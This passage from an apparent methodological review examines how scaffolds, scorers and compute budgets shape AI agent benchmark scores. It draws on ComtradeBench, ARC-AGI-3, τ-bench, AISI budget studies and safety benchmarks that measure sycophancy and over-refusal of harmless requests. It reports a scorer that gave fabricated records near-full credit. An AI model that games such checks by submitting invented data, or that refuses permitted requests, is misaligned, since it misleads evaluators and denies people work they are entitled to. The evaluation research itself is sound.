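*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested whether an evaluator can predict an agent's result on a whole benchmark from a subset of its tasks, using data from 33 scaffolds across Terminal-Bench 2.0 and seven HAL benchmarks. The preferred method keeps the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, and uses those agents to learn how results on the subset translate into full scores. In the hardest scaffold test, Ndzomga left out every agent that used a particular scaffold, chose the tasks from the remaining agents' results, and then predicted the results of the agents left out.

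The best method for each benchmark produced rankings that had an average correlation of 0.92 with the actual rankings, and it put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Predictions of the scores themselves were worse, with an average R² of 0.65, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average score every time. On Online-Mind2Web, R² was negative, although the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

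The test predicts how a model will rank in a new scaffold from that model's own results in the same scaffold, on fewer tasks, so it doesn't show that models keep their order when the scaffold changes. The selected tasks also count towards the full score, which raises the correlation. On Online-Mind2Web, Ndzomga's method gave a rank correlation of 0.91 for left-out scaffolds, while inter-scaffold reliability on the same benchmark was 0.15. The 0.91 is closer in meaning to the system reliability of 0.974, since both measure how well the ranking of complete systems would hold if the tasks changed.

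Ndzomga suggests that rankings are stable because a scaffold can rarely lift a weak model past a much stronger one, or because few scaffolds favour particular models, but says the data can't distinguish these explanations. The first explanation fits the comparison of HAL with the coding leaderboards.

DIF could explain why scores are harder to predict than rankings. Suppose agents that solve half of the selected tasks usually solve 40% of the benchmark, but solve 50% with a new scaffold that makes the unselected tasks easier. Predictions would then be about 10 points too low for every agent in that scaffold, but their order would still be right. However, the average R² was even lower, at 0.54, when Ndzomga left out a random fifth of the agents instead of a whole scaffold. R² can be low for small groups of agents with similar scores even when prediction errors are modest, so the drop in R²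 isn't good evidence of DIF by itself.

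## When does the scaffold do the work that the benchmark claims to test?

In the results so far, a new scaffold made some tasks easier and others harder, but stronger models still usually scored higher. A scaffold can also make the decisions that a benchmark is supposed to test, and then every model scores about the same, regardless of ability. In item response terms, the items' discrimination falls to zero, so no choice of anchor items can recover the models' abilities from the results.

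Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found this problem in ComtradeBench, a benchmark some of them had built. The benchmark tests whether an agent can reliably download trade records from a faulty service. The service sends the records in pages and sometimes repeats rows, mixes in totals, refuses requests or fails briefly. The agent has to fetch every page, retry after errors, remove duplicates and totals, and submit the clean records.

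In the original setup, the model only filled in details such as which query to run, and the scaffold did the rest. A script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, while Kimi and Claude each scored 97.5. On one task, Qwen2.5-7B and the ten times larger Llama-3.3-70B got identical scores on every seed (the number that fixes the random faults in a run).

The original leaderboard did show some differences in score. The benchmark's release page, *ComtradeBench*, gives GPT-5 an average of 93.2 and Llama 89.3, both below the script. But nearly all of Llama's deficit came from a single run of one task, which scored 18.7. Two reruns of that task scored 97.5 and 94.5. GPT-5 lost points on the same task partly because its log was too short. Neither gap is good evidence of how well these models handle bad data.

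### Crossing the scaffold with the scorer

A separate fault was that the original scorer never compared the submitted records with the correct ones. It checked, for instance, whether the number of rows matched the number the agent had reported. Zhang and colleagues submitted 2,345 invented records in the right format, and these scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the true records. An empty submission with a tidy log scored 0.648.

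Zhang and colleagues replaced this scorer with F1, the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of submitted records that are correct, and the share of correct records that the agent submitted. They also defined three levels of scaffold:

- L0 is the original scaffold, which makes every important decision.
- L1 handles the paging and writes the final file, but the model decides whether to retry or skip a page after an error.
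- L2 leaves everything to the model, including writing out the cleaned records and submitting them.

They then ran seven models on the duplicates task, five times each at L0 and at L2, and graded every run with both scorers. At L0, every model got 0.987 from the original scorer and an F1 of 1. The table shows the results at L2.

| Model | F1 at L2 | Original scorer at L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.000 | 0.902 |
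| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.768 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.781 |
| GPT-4o | 0.400 | 0.614 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.000 | 0.523 |

At L0 all seven models submit byte-identical files, so fixing only the scorer cannot separate them. Fixing only the scaffold does separate them, but the scores are wrong. Llama gets 0.523 for entirely wrong data, and GPT-5 scores 0.18 lower than Claude Sonnet 4.6 although both submitted perfect data.

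Most of the improvement on this task comes from returning the decisions to the models, though, since even the original scorer ranks all four models with perfect data above the other three at L2. The scorer's fault would matter more if agents learned to invent records.

With both repairs in place, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on five tasks, with ten seeds per task. Average F1 ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.000 for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B.

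### The condition and the two repairs

Zhang and colleagues propose that a score be read as a measure of the model only if the scaffold leaves the model the decisions that the benchmark claims to measure. If it doesn't, the evaluator can either return those decisions to the model, as L2 does, or relabel the score as that of a whole system. At L0 with the F1 scorer, ComtradeBench's claim about the models' abilities is wrong, but its results are still correct and useful for someone who just wants clean trade data, because they show that any of these models will do and the cheapest is best.

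A decision left to the model tests it only if the choice varies and affects the result. At L1, retries carried no penalty, and the three models Zhang and colleagues tested never skipped a page in 120 runs. All three retrieved about 83% of the records. When the researchers limited the number of requests, the models skipped 38 times in another 120 runs. But in half of those runs, the limit fell partway through from eight requests to five, the same as the number of pages, so each error lost the model one page whether it retried or skipped. With four spare requests, errors hardly mattered. The choice could separate good decisions from bad ones only when the limit was somewhere in between.

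### When a bare scaffold adds work

Removing a scaffold's help can add demands that have little to do with the construct. At L2 the model has to copy every cleaned record into a single submission, at about 54 tokens per record. One ComtradeBench task has 750 records, which would take about 40,000 tokens, but the output limit was 6,000 tokens for some models and 12,000 for others. Even a model that made every decision correctly could score at most 0.26 with the lower limit or 0.46 with the higher one. The six models that tried the task scored between 0.000 and 0.127, and Zhang and colleagues left it out of their averages.

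The same demand may explain the zeros at the bottom of the range. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to models failing to produce the submission, not to bad decisions, and point out that Llama retrieved most of the records at L1. That comparison is weak evidence, because the L1 scaffold did the paging. Without the two models at zero, the range narrows to between about 0.61 (GPT-4o-mini) and 0.974. Letting models submit record numbers instead of whole records would reduce the copying, but Zhang and colleagues haven't tried it.

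A bare setup can also change what a particular item tests. The duplicates task was meant to test the removal of duplicates, but for GPT-4o it tested recovery from a numbering mistake. In all 30 runs, GPT-4o began by requesting page 0, although the pages start at 1, and received an error message with a misleading flag to retry. In 14 runs it went on to try page 1 and then removed the duplicates perfectly. In the other 16 it repeated the same request until it gave up and submitted no records.

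Memory is a more disputed case. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Its standard scaffold discards the model's private reasoning after each move and drops the oldest moves when the history gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with this scaffold, and 38.3% when the software kept the model's reasoning and summarised old moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on a set of non-public games with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning.

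*When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested when lost history matters. In 200 artificial episodes, a small OpenAI model needed a fact that had dropped out of its context. It succeeded every time if it could look the fact up again, but only 7.5% of the time if it couldn't, which is about chance. A small Anthropic model showed the same contrast. A scaffold that drops old text therefore adds a test of note-taking, but only on tasks where the model can't find the information again.

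Lencevicius also changed the ARC-AGI-3 scaffold one part at a time for Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. The average score was 9 with the standard scaffold and 72 with the one that preserves reasoning. Summarising old moves instead of dropping them, while still inviting the model to take notes, raised the average to 63 without preserving any reasoning. These figures are rough, because they come from one run per game and the games were chosen for their large gap. Two runs of the standard scaffold on the same game scored 58 and 18.

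Whether note-taking is an unfair extra demand depends on the construct being measured. ARC Prize believes that an artificial general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down, so the standard scaffold is appropriate for that construct. OpenAI replies that it trains and deploys its models with their reasoning retained, so the standard scaffold tests them under conditions in which people seldom use them. Both scores are valid measures of different things.

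### An audit of τ-bench

Zhang and colleagues also checked other benchmarks for these faults. They found neither in the scorer of τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. It compares the final state of a database with the correct one, and it gave no credit when they corrupted a single entry in a successful run. They then classified the scorers of nine agent benchmarks, mostly from the source code, and found that only ComtradeBench relied purely on format and self-reports, so the two faults probably rarely occur together.

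Researchers tested the effect of the scaffold by running three models in each of the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench. Each combination of model and scaffold ran once on the same 15 retail tasks.

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

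GPT-4o's score varied by up to 0.267 across scaffolds, or four tasks out of 15. But when Zhang and colleagues reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the tool-calling scaffold without changing anything, its score rose by 0.133, from 0.733 to 0.867. If that rerun is typical, the best and worst of four equivalent scaffolds would differ by about 0.2 by chance, which is close to the range observed for each model. None of the differences between a model's best and worst scaffold was statistically significant. The most suggestive result is that all three models did worst with the same scaffold, ReAct, which would happen about one time in 16 if the scaffolds were equivalent.

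Even a clear difference wouldn't show that a τ-bench scaffold makes decisions for the model, because the scaffolds may differ only in how they handle the model's output. The tool-calling scaffold, for example, ends a run after a badly formatted call, while ReAct tolerates it. Zhang and colleagues mark the benchmark as failing their condition because its scores changed between scaffolds. In ComtradeBench, however, the sign that the scaffold had taken over the decisions was that scores did not differ between models. A proper test would involve listing the decisions that τ-bench is meant to measure and reassigning them one at a time, as the ComtradeBench levels do. Zhang and colleagues leave that for future work.

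### Tools that supply the tested skill

ARC-AGI-3 has clearer examples of scaffolds that contain the answer. The ARC Prize Foundation released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, also describes scaffolds that researchers built by hand with three public games in mind. On a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without one of these scaffolds and 97.1% with it. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the scaffold. The model's weights did not change, so the gain came from strategies that people had put into the software, which suited only some games.

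General-purpose tools can also let a model avoid the skill a benchmark claims to test. OSWorld is a benchmark of everyday computer tasks that many people read as a test of using a graphical interface. Epoch AI found that about 15% of its tasks need only a command line, and that a model can do a further 30% by using the command line and Python instead of the interface. A scaffold that provides a command line therefore lets a model do up to 45% of the tasks by scripting, whereas a model with only a mouse and keyboard has to work through the interface. The difficulty of those tasks relative to the rest would probably differ between the two scaffolds, which is differential item functioning (DIF) with a known cause.

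A model can also answer from memory instead of using the tested skill, even when the scaffold leaves every decision to the model. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) switched off the search tools on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-search questions. MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% correctly, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%. Search added 28.5 points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek. With search, MiniMax scored higher, 73% against 70%, although search helped DeepSeek far more (2.2 logits against 1.2). Running a benchmark with the relevant tool switched off is an easy way to find such cases.

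When a model writes its own tools, it is harder to tell whether the model or the scaffold makes the decisions. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, had models build complete scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3 and revise them twice. Across 27 attempts, the scaffolds' scores ranged from zero to nearly perfect. Each model played the games through software it had designed, so any help from the scaffold was also the model's own work. Under Zhang and colleagues' condition, such a scaffold can still test the model, provided the construct includes building tools.

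Scaffolds that leave the decisions to the model may have little effect on success. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran three models in two simple scaffolds on tasks from eight scientific fields. The choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variance in success, compared with 41.4% for the models' reasoning ability.

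Ríos-García and colleagues then gave the model part of the solution by copying steps from an earlier successful run into its history. On routine tasks, such as training a model to predict a material's properties, one or two steps raised the success rate. On tasks that require forming and testing hypotheses, such as identifying an unknown molecule from its spectra, the model improved only when it received nearly the whole solution.

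## Does a larger budget change the construct or only the score?

Unlike a scaffold, which can supply part of a solution, a larger budget only lets the model work for longer or try more often. It may therefore raise scores without changing what the benchmark measures, depending on which budget the evaluator raises and how the benchmark counts success.

### Five kinds of budget

An evaluator can limit a model's reasoning tokens, steps, independent attempts, clock time or spending. Giving two models the same limit on one of these seldom gives them the same limit on another. When Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, switched on a light reasoning mode in five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per answer and Qwen3.5-397B used 2,639. Steps vary too, because one may be a short command and the next a whole program. Clock time depends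 on the speed of the provider's servers.

A $10 limit is a different test condition from one year to the next, because the same money buys more performance. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed score on one index of benchmarks falls by a median factor of 73 a year, though the estimate varies enormously with the score chosen.

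Extra tokens, steps, time or money usually prolong a single run, in which the model can build on its earlier work, whereas each extra attempt starts from scratch. These two ways of increasing the budget can have opposite effects on a comparison between models.

### When a low limit rewards brevity

Suppose the software stops each run after L tokens. Then

P(success within L) = P(success with no limit) × P(at most L tokens needed, given success).

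A model's expected score on an item under a limit is its success rate without the limit multiplied by the share of its successful runs that fit within the limit. The first factor is the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure, while the second also depends on how briefly the model works. Suppose a model would solve each of two items 80% of the time without a limit. If 95% of its successful runs on the first item fit within the limit, but only 25% on the second, it will score 76% and 20%. The limit therefore puts two equally hard items 2.5 logits apart in difficulty.

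A small token budget lowers scores most on long tasks. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, took the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks and compared its token use with the time a skilled person needs. A task that takes a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. The true increase may be steeper, because the comparison leaves out tasks that no agent solved within its budget.

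A limit can also test how well an agent manages its budget. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens per run, and some of those that ran out improved substantially when the researchers removed the limit. But in 39 of 60 runs, the agent itself declared the task complete. A larger budget wouldn't have helped one agent that stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens left after concluding that a workload of millions of cases contained only 49.

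### Speeded tests and extra time

Psychologists distinguish speed tests, which have easy items and a tight time limit, from power tests, which have hard items and ample time. Most school exams are a mixture. A student who runs out of time usually misses the last questions, whereas a model with a separate limit for each item fails on the longest ones.

Research on extra test time for students with disabilities addresses a similar question. If extra time helps only students whose disability slows them down, the usual limit lowered their scores without affecting anyone else's. Stephen Sireci, Stanley Scarpati and Shuhong Li reviewed this research in 2005 and found that extra time tended to raise scores in both groups, with larger gains among students with disabilities. So under the usual limit, the tests partly measured speed for many students without disabilities too.

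Unequal gains are harder to interpret for AI models than for students. A student with dyslexia who gains from extra time presumably already knew the material. A newer model that gains more from a larger budget than an older one may be better at keeping track of a long task and recovering from mistakes, abilities that many agent benchmarks are meant to test.

Evaluators sometimes want a tight token limit. METR (2026) quotes AISI's explanation that, without a cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates on AISI's cyber tasks were too high to calculate the length of task a model can handle. The cap keeps the tasks useful for telling strong models apart, but it does so partly by turning a power test into a speed test.

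### Several attempts at one item

The score pass@k counts an item as solved if any of *k* independent attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Evaluators usually make *n* attempts, with *n* at least *k*, and count the *c* successes. The standard estimate is the chance that *k* of those attempts, drawn at random, include a success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

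where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting p = 0.2 into the first formula gives 67%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

In a hypothetical panel, half the models always solve item A and the other half never do, while every model solves item B with probability 0.2 per attempt. The same arithmetic applies to two models, C and D. Model C always solves half of a benchmark's items and never solves the rest, while D solves each item with probability 0.2 per attempt.

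| Attempts | Item A, or model C | Item B, or model D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 50% | 49% |
| 4 | 50% | 59% |
| 5 | 50% | 67% |

Item B is 1.4 logits harder than item A with one attempt but 0.7 logits easier with five, and model D overtakes model C at the fourth attempt. Each model's chance of solving each item on a single attempt stays the same. The reversals come from averaging, since for any one model, the item with the higher chance on a single attempt always has the higher pass@k.

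Allowing more attempts changes what the average score measures. With one attempt, the score depends on both range (how many items a model can ever solve) and consistency. As the number of attempts *k* grows, consistency matters less, until the score depends only on range.

Repeated attempts can also cause false positives in tests for differential item functioning (DIF). Allowing five attempts raises the log-odds of success by 1.7 logits on an item with a 5% single-attempt success rate and by 3.4 on one with a 50% rate, so a test based on log-odds would flag DIF even though every single-attempt rate was unchanged. The quantity −ln(1 − pass@k) avoids this because it is exactly *k* times as large for *k* attempts as for one on every item, but comparing single-attempt rates is simpler.

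Real tasks resemble both items. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Based on these figures, more attempts would raise its score from about half to two-thirds at most. But METR runs each task only six times, and a model with a 10% chance of solving a task would fail all six runs 53% of the time, so some of the tasks GPT-5 never solved are probably more like item B.

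### Scores as a function of budget

Earlier work also found large gains from repeated attempts. METR quotes a summary reporting that the accuracy of AlphaCode, an early programming system, rose from near zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. It also cites *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study in which Bradley Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved by at least one attempt often grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts. In one of their tests, an open DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of a set of software issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt, so the weaker DeepSeek model led only because it had a far larger budget.

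The broadest recent comparison is AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It tested three generations of models each from Anthropic and OpenAI in one scaffold on five benchmarks. Models could submit many answers in a run, and a run counted as a success if any answer was right. In half of the runs, the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was correct.

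The table shows the average gain when the limit rose from the top of the usual range to the new maximum. The last two columns compare one run that uses the whole maximum with ten runs that share it.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit | Gain (points) | One run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 66% | 72% |
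| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 63% | 65% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 42% | 61% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50% | 78% |

Such gains depend on the starting budget. AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on software tasks between 1 and 10 million tokens, whereas the table shows a gain of 1.3 points for TerminalBench, because the table starts at 7.3 million. The two large gains also varied between models, with a spread of 10 to 11 points around the average. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, so solving one more adds about 8 points.

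On Humanity's Last Exam, the rule for submitting answers seems to change the construct. Allowing many answers instead of one raised the score by 9 points when the model received no feedback and by 25 when it was told whether each answer was right. Getting most of the gain took 12 or 13 answers. A model that gives the right answer after being told that its first eleven were wrong has shown that it can generate and eliminate candidates, which isn't the same as knowing the answer. Feedback changes the construct less on a programming task, where programmers would normally run the tests anyway.

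### Do the curves cross?

If one model leads at a small budget and another at a large one, no single budget gives the right ranking. There is little evidence that language models change places in this way. AISI compared seven models on two simulated networks, at budgets of up to 100 million tokens, and each generation did better than its predecessor at a fixed budget. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models from OpenAI at three levels of reasoning effort, and the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, scored higher than gpt-oss-20b throughout, but the gap changed a great deal. On the programming benchmark SciCode, each extra token added five times as many points to the larger model's score as to the smaller one's, but on tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, it added fewer. Some of that difference probably reflects how close the models already were to the maximum score.

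The gap between generations may also widen or narrow depending on how the evaluator spends the extra budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gained more from longer runs but, on all five benchmarks, gained less from splitting a budget across ten runs. On FrontierMath, three of them did worse with the split budget. With only six models, even the strongest of these five trends falls just short of statistical significance, and newer models that already solve more on the first run have less left to gain. Even so, comparing one model's long run with another's best of ten would be risky.

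The score curves of people and agents do cross as the budget grows. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) studied open-ended problems in which an agent can keep improving its score. It gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 problems and rated the best solution so far on the Elo scale used in chess. Independent attempts provide a baseline. If one side makes ten independent attempts and the other makes one, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the odds favour the first side by 10 to 1. On the Elo scale, that is 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget, whatever the problem.

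Several agents at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in budget, so continuing a run was better than starting again. All four agents gained less at the largest budgets. In programming contests that last for days, agents levelled off within a day, while the strongest human contestants kept improving and overtook them. Comparing the two after an hour would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing them after several days. METR has proposed reporting the largest budget at which an agent still matches a person with the same budget.

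Many curves of score against budget come from long runs that the analyst scores as if they had stopped earlier. METR warns that this is equivalent to a real limit only if the agent would have behaved the same way under that limit. An agent that knows it has only 1 million tokens may hurry or submit a rough answer first, so these curves can understate performance at small budgets.

### Time horizons

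METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the task length (measured by how long a skilled person takes) at which the model has a given chance of success, usually 50%. It estimates the horizon by fitting a logistic curve to the model's success rate across tasks of different lengths. This resembles an item response model in which human time fixes each task's difficulty in advance, so the fit cannot show whether a larger budget changes the tasks' order of difficulty.

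The budget clearly changes the horizon. AISI estimated 80% horizons on its cyber tasks at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. With the larger budget, the frontier model's horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14, and another recent model's rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. AISI says that more compute widens the gap between models, which is true in hours, but the ratio between these two models' horizons grew only from 3 to 3.5, a small change given how rough the estimates are. The 14-hour figure is also an extrapolation, because the longest task in this set is 12 hours, according to AISI.

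The estimated speed of progress also depended on the budget. Across models from the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. If the lower budget had shortened every model's horizon by the same factor, the trend would have been the same at both budgets.

Before publishing a model's time horizon, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

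### Which items gain?

Larger budgets often seem to help most on hard items. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) sorted MMLU-Pro questions by how often models solved them with an ordinary chain of thought, then used 15 to 20 times as much computation.

| Questions | Before | Gain (points) | Gain (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94.4% | 2.2 | 0.52 |
| Medium | 53.0% | 8.5 | 0.35 |
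| Hard | 8.4% | 9.0 | 0.83 |

Easy questions gained more than medium ones in log-odds, so the steady pattern in percentage points is partly a ceiling effect. The gain on hard questions is also suspect. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so a score of 8.4% is below what guessing would give, and the group may include questions that models got wrong by bad luck. The chain-of-thought study by Li and colleagues has the same problem.

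McFadyen and colleagues found that later generations of models mostly added harder tasks to those they could solve, most clearly on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the cyber tasks. As in *CurveShift*, one would expect much of this even if the tasks kept their relative difficulties. AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set, which is harder to explain with a single scale of ability.

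In another study, extra tokens helped mainly on easier tasks. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) had agents train another model and tracked that model's scores as the agents used more tokens. Scores on school mathematics and simple programming rose, mostly in the first half of the budget, but scores on competition mathematics soon stopped rising. The agents kept refining their first strategy when they needed a different one. A larger budget therefore helps with an item that is hard because it is long, but may do little if the model has started with the wrong approach.

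Records of how many tokens a model chose to use can't establish which items benefit from a larger budget. In *AcademiClaw* (2026), the two models that used the most tokens did not score higher on the tasks where they used more. But a model tends to work longest on the tasks it finds hardest, which could hide a real benefit. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes a related distinction between using more compute because tasks are larger and using more on the same task. Only using more compute on the same task changes the elicitation condition.

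Nobody appears to have run a formal DIF test across budgets. McFadyen and colleagues' data cover six models, with five runs per task in each feedback condition. Data of that size could show whether long tasks as a group gain more than short ones, but not which individual tasks have shifted.

### What a failure or a plateau shows

Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities often want to conclude that a model lacks them. A success at any budget proves that the model can do the task under those conditions, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. If a model fails a task five times out of five, its true success rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes about 60 failures in a row.

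A flat curve is better evidence than a single low score, but it covers only one way of using the budget. On HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues found almost no gain between 16,000 and 10 million tokens in a single run, but splitting those 10 million tokens across ten runs raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. joelbkr makes the same point in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* about RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks where one long attempt levels off but a scaffold can make many short attempts and keep the highest-scoring solution. Liu and colleagues found that on one of their packing problems, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat both one long session and ten short ones.

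One model's plateau is weak evidence about how the next model will respond to a larger budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger token budget barely improved one model's score on Cybench, a set of security challenges. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, reports that such plateaus were common until about November 2025. The newer models in that study kept improving as budgets grew, and about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. On one simulated network that would take an expert about 20 hours to break into, no model AISI tested succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

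These figures are estimates of underelicitation, the gap between what a model scores in a default test and what it can do when evaluators give it a better chance. The gap ranges from almost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro to about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam and a sevenfold difference in AISI's time horizon. More work on the scaffold would probably reveal larger gaps, since McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods. A run with AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so cost is a weak reason not to measure the gap on a single task, though repeating such runs over many tasks is expensive.

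High-budget scores can overstate what a model can do in practice when they depend on a perfect grader. If a model finds the right answer in one of a hundred attempts, something still has to pick it out. A program can do that for code that must pass tests or a proof that a computer can check. In areas without such checks, Brown and colleagues found that common ways of choosing an answer, such as taking the most frequent one, stopped improving after several hundred attempts, even though the share of problems with at least one right answer kept rising.

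## Do tests of behaviour depend on conditions more than tests of ability?

Benchmarks such as GAIA and SWE-bench test maximal performance, which is what an examinee can do when it tries. Psychologists, following Lee Cronbach, distinguish this from typical behaviour, which is what an examinee tends to do. Personality questionnaires test typical behaviour, as do many AI safety benchmarks, which measure how often a model flatters users, relies on stereotypes or refuses harmless requests.

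The distinction affects how to read a change in scores. In the running example, a model solves arithmetic items 27% of the time when it answers at once and 65% of the time when it reasons. It can evidently solve them 65% of the time, so an evaluator can take the highest success rate over all conditions *c* as the best estimate of ability:

A = max p(c).

Suppose instead that a model agrees with users' mistaken opinions 30% of the time under one prompt and 60% under another. Neither prompt shows the model trying harder. Its tendency is an average over the conditions in which people use it:

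T = Σ w(c) p(c),

where w(c) is the share of use under condition *c*. Two evaluators who disagree about typical use will get different values of T from the same data, and neither has made a mistake. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model will ever misbehave needs the worst condition instead of the average, which makes the search more like a test of ability.

It may not be clear which direction of change in behaviour is better. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, 2026) fitted two-parameter item response models to eight safety benchmarks, treating safe responses as correct answers. Across 134 AI models, scores on two benchmarks that test whether models refuse harmful requests correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with scores on a benchmark that tests whether they answer harmless requests that look dangerous. A condition that makes models more cautious would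 therefore raise some safety scores and lower others.

### Four safety benchmarks in four configurations

The largest experiment on this question is *Safety Under Scaffolding*, whose author registered the hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the data. It ran six frontier models on 2,617 items in four configurations:

- a direct call to the model;
- ReAct, with a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt;
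- a critic, in which a second copy of the model reviews the answer for bias, flattery and errors, and the first copy may revise it;
- map-reduce, in which the model splits the task into sub-questions, answers each one separately and combines the results.

This gave 62,808 responses, and the analysis used 60,112 of them. Most of the excluded responses were Gemini's 2,000 sycophancy responses, which came from the wrong version of the model. The table shows the safety score for direct calls and the change in percentage points with each scaffold.

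| Benchmark | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social stereotypes) | 90.8% | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 83.5% | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusing the right requests) | 74.5% | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy (resisting the user's opinion) | 33.8% | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |

ReAct and the critic each lowered safety by an average of 0.8 points across the four benchmarks, within the study's preset 2-point margin for equivalence. The critic's average combines a large loss on BBQ with a gain on TruthfulQA.

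Map-reduce lowered the average by 7.3 points, a loss that was significant in all 18 versions of the main analysis. In a broader exploratory set of 384 versions, 256 included map-reduce, and the loss was significant in 91% of those. The versions reanalyse the same responses with different choices, such as which models to include, so they show that the result doesn't depend on those choices, but they aren't independent replications.

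The gain from map-reduce on XSTest and OR-Bench could reflect fewer refusals overall rather than better judgement. GPT-5.2 refused fewer harmless requests (37% instead of 57%), but Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful ones (83% instead of 94%). Three-quarters of the prompts are harmless, so if a model's refusal rate fell by 10 points on both harmless and harmful prompts, its score would rise by 5 points. The same change would lower the score if most of the prompts were harmful.

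The critic also changed the relative difficulty of BBQ's items. Each question follows a short passage that invites a stereotype. When the passage doesn't contain the answer, the correct response is "unknown". The critic raised accuracy on these questions from 96.8% to 98.6%, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions where the passage did contain the answer. The gap between the two kinds of question grew by about 1.8 logits.

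A follow-up experiment points to the critic's instructions as the cause. It sent questions through a fixed chain of four calls and varied only the wording of the instructions. With neutral instructions, accuracy on BBQ, a test of bias, stayed within 4 points of the direct score for every model. With strong instructions to look for bias, it fell in all six models, by 2 to 22 points. Under the strong instructions, the models answered "unknown" to 32% of the questions whose answers were in the passage, compared with 9% when asked directly.

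### One scaffold, opposite effects

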